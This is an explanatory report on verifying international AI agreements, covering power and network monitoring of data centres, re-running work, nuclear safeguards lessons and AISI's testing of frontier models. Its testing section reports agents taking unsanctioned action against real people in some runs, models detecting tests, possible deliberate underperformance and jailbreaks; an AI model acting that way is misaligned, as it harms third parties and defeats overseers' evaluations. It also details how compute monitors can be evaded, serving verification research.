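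An outside sensor removes that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models new to their software. They also tried four ways of disguising training, testing each against a detector built from examples of only the other three. The detectors caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time and the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time. An additional rule raised the fourth figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so even an operator who escaped detection would train much more slowly.

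Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded permitted work and used a monitor to flag anything different, rather than teaching software to recognize forbidden work. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary serving, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

At that false-alarm rate, a site with 100,000 chips and a monitor on each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A usable system would have to look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, which a large training run should cause. Both experiments also used a single chip, and Kimpson's test model had only 168 million weights, far fewer than a leading model.

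The recordings of permitted work are also a weak point. If they left out a type of permitted work, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, so the verifier could tell that something was wrong. But if the operator secretly ran training while the verifier was recording, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of failure. The verifier can test the monitor with known training, but Kimpson found that this did not expose every kind of corruption.

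### How much work a power meter can miss

Recognising a type of work is easier than measuring how much of it took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computation an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. It depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Leaving aside overheads such as cooling, the energy reading allows hidden work of up to:

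β = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden

Here β is the hidden work as a share of the machine's capacity, and h is the share that the declared work uses. Each declared operation uses between r_low and r_high units of energy, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use. Suppose the declared work takes half the machine (h = 0.5) and uses between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy per operation, while a hidden operation can use as little as 0.8. The operator runs the declared work at 1.0, lets the verifier assume 1.4, and uses the difference for hidden work. The hidden work can then take up 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or a quarter of the machine's capacity.

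Hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Using measurements from Nvidia A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found that, in the worst case, hidden work could equal 1.16 times a chip's full output. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. They also found an actual schedule that hid work equal to at least 0.41 of a chip's full output. Much tighter conditions, including the right to re-run the declared work, lowered the limit to 0.059, which at a site with 100,000 chips would still equal the full output of about 5,900.

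These results are consistent with the successful detection tests. The detectors use rapid changes in the current and were tested only against disguises that somebody thought to try, whereas the formula uses total energy and allows for the worst case. An inspector would be unwise to rely on a power meter alone against a government determined to cheat.

### Watching the network and re-running the work

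Serving a model to users needs much less traffic between groups of chips than training a large model does. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team have therefore proposed that a verifier could use external network equipment to cap this traffic, which would stop the groups from efficiently training one model together. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they acknowledge that better methods of training across scattered sites would make such rules harder to verify.

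Cankaya and colleagues designed a device for the boundary of the data centre. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, of all data entering or leaving. The verifier keeps only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and requires the operator to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where a computer repeats the computation and checks the result.

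Random sampling makes this practical. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks will find at least one 96 per cent of the time, however many records there are.

The device also rewrites unused parts of the network messages and sends the messages on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot hide signals in them. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because optical splitters let each side watch what the device sends but not interfere with it. The device can show only that no undeclared results left through the monitored cables, so guards or cameras have to make sure that results cannot leave any other way. The design still needs physical testing. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers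 for a few months.

Re-running an AI model's work to check it is difficult because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question. Computers round numbers as they add them, so changing the order of the additions can change the result. In one experiment, 1,000 identical runs of a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, addressed this by having the operator and verifier use the same starting point for the model's random choices. More than 98 per cent of the tokens (words and word fragments) then matched exactly. The method could detect a cheaper, compressed version of a model from 300 tokens.

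A cryptographic proof would avoid re-running anything, but it is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a small model. Sampling also works for training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that divides fine-tuning into small blocks, stores hashes of the intermediate results and repeats selected blocks inside a protected part of a processor.

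Re-running is more powerful when the verifier also counts chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can account for 6.8 million, the remaining 400,000 are about a seventh of what DeepSeek reported using to train V3. The verifier can therefore rule out a training run of V3's size at that site in that month without knowing how those remaining hours were used. But the count covers only the chips that the verifier knows about. To find secret sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, RAND, 2025) proposes using inspections, supplier records and whistleblowers.

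Amodo is now combining network monitoring and re-running in a pilot on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The red team's independence is valuable because in most experiments so far, the same researchers designed both the detector and the attacks on it.

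### The engineers this takes

| Design | What it can prove | State in late 2026 | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | A chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Prototype; Nvidia is developing its own | Firmware, networks, cryptography |
| Signed reports | A genuine chip runs approved firmware | Available on some chips; best for single-chip checks | Firmware, cryptography, hardware security |
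| Flexible hardware guarantees | The work on a chip follows agreed rules | Design | Chip design, tamper resistance, formal proof |
| Power monitoring | A chip is serving a model, not training one | Laboratory tests on single chips | Electronics, signal processing, machine learning |
| Network monitoring | No undeclared results left through the monitored cables | Design; Amodo is piloting network taps | Networks, optics, programmable chips |
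| Re-running samples | Declared work ran as stated | Software exists for serving; pilot on one rack | Machine learning systems, cryptography |

The field is small. About 40 people spent two days at a workshop in Berkeley in early 2026 agreeing on what to build, according to Naci Cankaya's forum post *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. Cankaya says the bottlenecks are talent and funding, and appeals for network engineers, cryptographers, optics specialists and people who build hardware for high-speed financial trading. The post is a recruiting call by someone in the field, so it is weak evidence of how many paid jobs exist.

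Newcomers are producing useful results, but much of the work happens on temporary fellowships or alongside another post. Kimpson is in the mathematics and statistics school at the University of Melbourne and is also affiliated with MATS, a research training programme. Cankaya and several of the people behind *DiFR* are affiliated with MATS too. Bruna Avellar did part of the work on chip exports during a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had contributors from more than 20 institutions. Equipment is less of an obstacle than it might seem, since both experiments with current probes used an H200 hosted by Amodo.

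### Objections

Verification is a form of surveillance, and its sensors can reveal more than a treaty requires. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered a model's design, and even users' text, from physical signals, so an inspector's probe could be used for industrial espionage. Designers can reduce the risk by collecting less data. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements, though someone still has to test what a spy could learn from the coarser signal. The network device gives the verifier only hashes. These measures protect well against a verifier who follows the rules, but somebody also has to secure the facility that repeats the work, because it handles the actual data.

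Chip makers have objected that new controls create security holes. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that back doors and remote off switches in its chips would help hackers. This is a serious objection to a mechanism that can disable a chip, but a much weaker one to a mechanism that answers a location query, and it hardly applies to a clamp around a power cable. Nvidia's later work on location software suggests that it objects more to compulsory controls than to the technology. That software is optional, so smugglers will not use it. The Chip Security Act would make such location checks compulsory.

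Location checks cost little compared with the chips, but probes need people on site, and re-running needs a secure facility with its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security could not staff all this itself, even with the $450 million the Trump administration requested for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want exporters and accredited private auditors to do much of the checking, although the accreditation system does not exist yet.

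The most awkward objection is that there is no treaty to verify. China has called the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026). Participants at the Berkeley workshop disagreed about how far working equipment would change leaders' minds. The argument for building it anyway is that hardware takes years to develop, while a political opening may last only months. That is a reasonable case for governments and donors to fund the work as insurance, but an individual engineer has no guarantee that anyone will use the result.

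### If no agreement comes

Some of the work would continue without a treaty. Location checks are the most likely to continue, because the United States wants to find smuggled chips whatever China agrees to. Businesses also want to know whether they are getting the model they pay for. Karvonen and colleagues report that some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 scored only 61 to 72 per cent on a rough measure of how closely the model's use of software tools matched that of a reference version. The re-running method that might one day be used to check a treaty can already be used to test these services.

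Domestic rules could create more demand. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between research, safety work and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes then limiting the share that goes to making models more capable. In its example disclosure, that share is 64 per cent.

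An auditor would struggle to check that figure with the tools available now. A probe can distinguish training from serving because they draw current differently, but an experiment to make a model safer may look exactly like one to make it more capable. Someone would have to read the code and understand why the company ran it, which calls for machine learning researchers more than electrical engineers.

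Without an agreement, work on flexible hardware guarantees and on devices designed for use between two hostile governments would suffer most, because few commercial customers need that much protection. The engineers would be at less risk of losing work, since financial exchanges and military networks already use much of the same monitoring equipment, and chip companies need people who can protect keys and firmware.

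## What arms control and nuclear safeguards experts bring

A power probe or a network tap is useful only if inspectors can get into the building, know how many buildings there are, and have an agreed next step when the readings look wrong. Governments have worked on these problems for about sixty years with nuclear weapons and almost thirty with chemical ones. Two professions do this work, and *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) points out that writers on AI tend to confuse them. Safeguards staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Arms control verifiers check that governments keep their agreements with each other, such as a cap on missiles.

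### How the inspectors work

Both professions usually start from a declaration. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty report how much nuclear material they hold and where. Inspectors then count it, weigh it, measure its radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Mauricio Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that even a false declaration helps inspectors. If Russia lists its missiles base by base, for example, the Americans can expose a lie by visiting one base, whereas they would have to find many bases to disprove a single total.

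Seals and cameras save inspectors from counting everything again. If a container's seal is intact and the video shows that nobody touched it, the last count still stands. Inspectors can also monitor a site's exits without going inside. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. They never entered the factory, but measured what came out of the gates, and X-rayed it when necessary, to confirm that no banned missile was leaving. The network device that Cankaya and colleagues designed for data centres applies the same idea to data.

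Satellites cover places that inspectors cannot visit. Several treaties forbid interfering with these satellites, whether by jamming them or by putting nets over mobile missiles. Some also require a country to open the roofs over its missiles so that the other side can count them from above.

The method with the most obvious use in AI is the information barrier, which confirms a fact without revealing the secret behind it. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. An electronic barrier measures the radiation from a closed container and shows only a green or a red light. Both sides have to examine the instrument, because it could reveal the host's secrets or be rigged by the host to show green. An article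 in Lawfare argues that software can serve as an information barrier better than people can, because both sides can read the code, while no inspector can promise to forget what he saw. It describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AISI and Anthropic in which all parties could inspect the code before it ran on their private data.

### The agency's numbers

The IAEA looks for the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, not the loss of every gram. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the current values. The time allowed for detection roughly matches the time a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts if it had already prepared everything else, as the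 Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains.

| Material | Significant quantity | Usual detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

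The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. It has a few hundred inspectors, and its regular safeguards budget in the early 2020s was roughly €150 million a year, less than the US Bureau of Industry and Security spends. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors.

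A treaty on AI chips would need its own significant quantity and its own deadline, and governments have agreed on neither. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips in about eight weeks, so an inspector looking for a hidden run of that kind would have less than two months to find it. With ten times as many chips, the run could in principle finish in six days. The quantity would also shrink as developers learned to train equally good models with less computation, whereas the IAEA has never had to lower its figure for plutonium for a reason like that.

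### Counting chips by sample

Suppose data-centre operators declare all their AI chips, but 1 per cent of the declared chips are missing. An inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see each chip. The chance that 300 checks find no missing chips is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

For a treaty, the number of missing chips would matter more than the percentage, so larger fleets would need more checks. If 2,000 missing chips are enough to matter, 300 checks will do for a fleet of 200,000, where they make up 1 per cent. A fleet of a million, where they make up 0.2 per cent, takes about 1,500 checks, and a fleet of ten million, where they make up 0.02 per cent, takes about 15,000. The inspector must also draw from the whole fleet and reach each chosen chip before the operator can bring in a substitute. *Domestic frontier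 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a more modest use of the same method, in which inspectors check random chips or racks for signs that someone has tampered with remote monitoring.

A missing chip may have broken and been scrapped, so its absence alone does not prove a violation. At the 0.45 per cent annual replacement rate of the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, a fleet of a million would lose 4,500 chips a year, more than twice the number the inspector is worried about. Records of scrapped chips would therefore matter as much as records of working ones. When the IAEA cannot explain a discrepancy, it often has the whole inventory checked again, a step that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* quotes the agency as calling "time consuming and costly".

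The calculation fails altogether for undeclared sites, because an inspector cannot draw a serial number that is not on the list. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb in the years before the 1991 Gulf War. Part of Iraq's secret programme was in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. Inspections under the standard safeguards agreements also missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. According to Baker, experts think the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report such facilities, and thought few countries could build them.

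After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit many more places and wipe surfaces to check for uranium particles. Progress is still slow, and in its report on 2021 the agency had not finished assessing whether secret activities existed in 60 of the 132 countries that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. An inspector looking for hidden chips could not use the wipes, because chips are not radioactive, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes.

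Iran also shows what inspectors lose when a government withdraws access. In 2021 it began to cut back its application of the protocol, and the IAEA lost what inspectors call continuity of knowledge about centrifuge manufacturing, according to a brief by the Washington think tank FDD (2026). By June 2026 the agency could not verify the status of several facilities or the material in them. The same gap would do even more damage with chips, because an inspector who returned after a year and found every chip in its rack would still not know what the chips had been used for.

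### How far the analogy goes

Researchers often compare AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from the comparison. Critics think most such lessons are misleading. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is too different from nuclear technology for the comparison to be a basis for policy.

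The nuclear analogy works best for supply. Getting the uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, which is why the IAEA concentrates on those materials. Advanced AI chips are also hard to make, come from a few companies and carry serial numbers. But they are ordinary commercial goods, and even a customer who wants 20,000 of them usually has an innocent reason.

Arms control experience helps less when inspectors have to judge what a technology is for. Sarin has no civilian use, so a chemical weapons inspector who finds it has found a violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons, which leaves the inspector to judge whether a capability is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear verifiers use physical measurements that any trained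 expert can check, while AI researchers have no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour before it happens. This is a strong objection to a treaty about what models can do, but a much weaker one to a limit on chips or training runs, because inspectors can count chips and time training runs.

An operator can switch a chip from serving customers to training in seconds, whereas a country needs days or weeks to turn even pure plutonium into bomb parts. That speed is a problem for any AI treaty. Copying is a worse problem, because a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, but counting chips won't reveal that weights were stolen. Counting chips could still limit how many copies run at once.

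Baker knew most of this in 2023 and still came to "qualified optimism". He considered only large training runs on specialised chips in data centres, and found that, with preparation, each foreseeable obstacle would be no worse than one that nuclear negotiators had overcome. The strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty had no known major failure. That record offers only limited reassurance, because hardly anyone had tested the Additional Protocols by building a secret facility under one, and a perfectly hidden violation would not appear in the record.

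He set two conditions. The first was affordable hardware checks that protect secrets, and engineers have since made real progress on those. The second was a weak early system that governments could strengthen later. No such system exists for AI, but governments built up the IAEA this way, starting with safeguards that covered only research reactors.

Christina Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses 24 of the agency's tools one at a time. She rates the feasibility of a hardware inventory, the simplest idea in this section, as low because no organisation has the power to demand one. She rates feasibility as high for a public database of news, patents, company announcements and chip shipments, which researchers could build without anyone's permission. Panda likewise thinks the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political and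 expects the same for AI.

### What negotiators know that engineers may not

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning all nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that they disagreed over whether each side could make three or seven inspections a year. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from a distance. Settling on a number takes a statistician who can work out how much more seven inspections would detect than three, and also someone who knows which number a government can accept.

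According to Baker's history, inspectors had to give some notice partly because the officials escorting them might not have permission to enter the building either. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers offered their own commercial plants for inspection. Similarly, under an AI treaty, American and Chinese companies would probably need to accept inspectors before anyone asked smaller countries to do so. Baker also found that the IAEA could adopt new inspection technology by majority vote, whereas each country had to ratify wider rights of access, which took years longer. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI inspection procedures to need constant revision because capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. A drafter who knows the IAEA's history would therefore let a technical committee change the treaty's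 thresholds.

People drafting AI treaties have already started to borrow from older ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes its ban on interfering with satellites from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and its challenge inspections, which one country can demand of another, from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Challenge inspections are a doubtful choice. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that countries tend not to demand them when the suspect has a powerful protector. The researchers would rather have unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically.

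Technical work can also come before political agreement. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods, and two years later the two countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit underground tests. Panda and McKeon want people in AI to prepare in the same way and propose an exchange between experts on verification.

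### People who have made the move

Krawec studied international relations and music at Stanford, then took a master's degree in non-proliferation at King's College London. She interned at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory the summer before she joined the IAEA, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Meet the People of IAEA Safeguards*. FAS's *Christina Krawec* also lists work at the US Defense Department and Google, and her own consultancy, which analyses satellite images and public sources. For her study of the IAEA's tools, which she wrote with the ERA:AI Fellowship, she had to work out what in a data centre corresponds to an itemised list of plutonium, down to the memory, network equipment and cooling. She could also describe how the agency runs its database of public sources, where analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting entries. Anyone planning an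 equivalent for AI needs that kind of detail to estimate how many staff it would require.

Sahil Shah came to AI from nuclear diplomacy. He advised on Iran policy at the European Leadership Network and has advised the Swiss delegation to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 2022. He now also runs a programme on AI and nuclear policy at the Institute for Security and Technology, according to the European Leadership Network's *Sahil V. Shah*. According to a biography in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, one of the programme's first participants went from research on nuclear cyberdefence to a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and then to consulting for the UN's disarmament office on military AI.

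Baker came to nuclear safeguards from AI. He did most of his nuclear study as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, and his later work on AI agreements started from an IAEA framework. An AI researcher can evidently learn a lot about safeguards from treaties and textbooks. But Baker admits that he found no detailed public sources on the informal bargaining over how to carry out verification, and a former negotiator would remember some of it.

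### Who would employ them

Negotiating experience is most useful in foreign ministries, the UN's disarmament office and the nonprofits that run unofficial talks between nuclear powers. Safeguards engineering is more useful to the groups designing inspections and tamper-proof equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access to data centres can often make up for immature technology, which would favour people with inspection experience. Yannick Mühlhäuser, who works on AI verification at the Future of Life Institute, is looking for ways to bring arms control specialists into the field, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

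Who hires the inspectors would depend on the type of treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 33 agreements and found that two-country treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while treaties among many countries used an institution's inspectors in almost half of cases. A deal between the United States and China would therefore probably create government jobs, open mainly to citizens with security clearances, while a global deal would probably create jobs for international civil servants.

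Pay could be a problem when hiring inspectors. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior machine learning engineers working on the most advanced models earn $500,000 to $3 million. This gap matters for inspectors who have to judge a model, but those who check seals and serial numbers don't need to be machine learning engineers.

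Diplomats are asking for this expertise more often. In Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify those risks, Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The American and Chinese presidents also discussed AI that month, but none of these efforts has yet produced an inspectorate.

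Nuclear diplomacy offers less work than it used to. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without a consensus document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that there is more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons meet, and introduces a project to find measures that China and the United States might both accept. This overlap is probably the easiest place for an arms control specialist to start, because the work requires someone who already understands nuclear weapons.

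## Testing frontier models for governments

A government that wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a power company needs people to give the model that kind of task and measure the result, because counting the chips used to train a model doesn't show what it can do. Britain founded AISI in November 2023 largely to do this testing. By December 2025, the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, the most capable of their time (MLex, 2025). Testing a model's hacking ability involves most of what the job requires.

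### Getting hold of the model

AISI cannot compel a company to show it a model. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It has depended on the companies' goodwill ever since.

Before every evaluation, the evaluators negotiate with the developer over which version of the model they will get, how long before release they will get it, and how many queries they can send. They also ask whether the developer will switch off the safety filters, whether they can read the model's reasoning, and what they may publish. These terms limit what the evaluators can conclude. A team that has an unfinished version for three days can report only on that version, and the developer may change the model before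 releasing it.

Access can also disappear for political reasons. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The companies restored access after 17 days. A gap that long could easily cover the whole period available for testing a model before release.

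### Choosing a question and building the tasks

Nobody can test whether a model is "dangerous" in general, so the team has to pick a narrower question. The AI Security Institute focuses on risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and that governments have a role in addressing. These include cyber misuse, criminal misuse and "dual-use science", meaning scientific abilities that can be used for good or harm. For cyber misuse, the team might test whether the model can get from an ordinary employee's laptop to the company's customer database without human help.

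The evaluators then build tasks to answer that question. The cyber team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains two kinds, according to the institute's August 2026 job advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. One is the capture-the-flag problem, a puzzle in which the solver breaks into a small program to find hidden text. The other is the cyber range, a simulated network that an attacker has to cross in many steps. The puzzles are easy to run and score, but a model can be good at them and still fail to find its way through a real network. Someone also has to solve each task by hand, because an impossible task makes every model look safer than it is.

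Testing a model can take a lot of preparation. CAISSI, the American testing centre, and the company Scale AI published a chemistry test in October 2026, on a subject the government chose. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts assembled 600 questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a malicious one, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale kept the questions private because models do misleadingly well on tests they have already seen.

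Scale then tested about 30 models. They typically answered half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent. For an official, the more useful finding was about refusals, which an accuracy score does not measure. Models often recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose but answered it anyway, and whether they answered did not depend on the balance of risk and benefit.

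### Getting the model's best performance

A model can score low on a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester made too little effort to draw it out. Evaluators therefore spend much of their time on elicitation, which means finding the conditions in which the model does best. They give it a command line and a web browser, rewrite the instructions, allow it more time and let it try again after a failure, since a real attacker would do the same. When the score stops rising, they have a rough idea of what the model can do, though somebody may later find a better method.

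The AI Security Institute (AISI) often runs cyber tests with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet. In July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations online. AISI disclosed this a week later in its *Incident Report*. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system and contained the problem within about an hour of finding it. An evaluation team therefore needs people who can build and monitor the test environment as well as people who understand models.

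### How sure the result is

Suppose the model reaches the customer database in 10 of 20 runs. The best estimate of its success rate is 50 per cent, but chance plays a large part in so few runs. Statisticians usually describe this uncertainty with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The usual approximation for the margin on either side is:

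margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of successes and n is the number of runs. For 10 successes in 20 runs, the margin is about 22 percentage points. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives a range from about 30 to 70 per cent. With 100 successes in 200 runs, both methods give about 43 to 57 per cent. Ten times as many runs cut the margin to roughly a third. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, which quickly becomes expensive on a cyber range, where one attempt can occupy a model for hours or days.

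Small samples are particularly misleading when a minister wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one. If the old model succeeds in 8 of 20 runs and the new one in 12 of 20, the number of successes has risen by 50 per cent. But the 20-point difference in success rates has a margin of error of about 30 points, so the new model's true success rate could be 10 points lower than the old one's.

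The formula applies only if the runs are independent, and they often aren't. The 200 runs may be 10 attempts at each of 20 tasks, and a model that has solved a task once will probably solve it again. If half of the variation in the results comes from differences between the tasks, the 200 runs are equivalent to only 200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 36, independent runs for estimating how the model would do on other tasks of this kind. The range then widens to about 34 to 66 per cent. The team would learn more from writing new tasks than from repeating the old ones.

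If a model fails in all n runs, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n. That is 15 per cent after 20 runs and 1.5 per cent after 200. Even the lower rate may not be reassuring, because an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts at that rate would have about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Writing for a minister

Testers can make a result more useful to ministers by expressing it as a length of time instead of a success rate on a simulated network. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking ability of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with that of open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten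 months through most of 2025. Officials can therefore plan on defenders having perhaps half a year after a closed model shows a new hacking ability before anyone can download something similar.

Senior evaluators also have to give judgements that no single test can settle. On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors sent a four-page warning to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without people. They concluded that, on the current course, AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace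 human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham read two passages to a parliamentary committee the next day and set out four principles for an international agreement: human control, transparency, independent verification and using AI for good. The MP Liam Byrne's transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), shows how easily a caveat written for ministers can be lost when it is in a separate sentence. After the first passage, Burnham remarked that the prospect of AI improving itself without people seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, attributed those words to the letter, although the passage he had just read was much more cautious. But the directors had put "though remain highly uncertain"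 in the middle of their main conclusion, and that caveat survived in both accounts.

### Where tests mislead a regulator

A test can show that a model has an ability much more reliably than it can show that the model lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that crosses the simulated network has that ability, but one that fails may succeed next month if someone finds a better prompt or tool. A rule that lets a company release any model that fails a hacking test therefore gives the company an incentive to choose less thorough testers. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluations can reliably forecast future models' abilities.

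Tests of safeguards have a similar weakness. AISI found jailbreaks, or ways around the safety features, in every model it had tested by December 2025, but MLex reported that jailbreaking took AISI's testers 40 times as long as it once had. A team with less time might have recorded some of the same safeguards as secure. A regulator who reads that a safeguard held needs to ask how long the testers tried and how skilled they were.

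Models can also detect that they are being tested. In an April 2026 post on what agents can learn about their surroundings, the AI Security Institute (AISI) described an agent that had identified the organisation testing it (summarised on the *AISI Blog*, 2026). This matters most for tests of behaviour. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, the regulator learns little about how it will behave in a customer's office. In tests of ability, a model may deliberately do badly, which is another reason to distrust a low score.

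Some testing errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. A simulated network may have no staff watching for intruders, so a model that gets through it might be caught on a real one. A model that answers chemistry questions correctly also may not be able to help a novice make something. Evaluators call that kind of help uplift. To measure it, researchers have to compare people who use the model with similar people who don't, which costs far more than testing the model on a set of questions. These distinctions will matter more once lawyers use evaluations as evidence in court.

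### Working at AISI

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024, when the government announced that it would open a San Francisco office. In June 2026 it reported more than 100, with experience in industry, universities and nonprofits, and an annual budget of £66 million. It also had priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion. Few other public bodies can offer an AI researcher unreleased models and enough computing power to study them.

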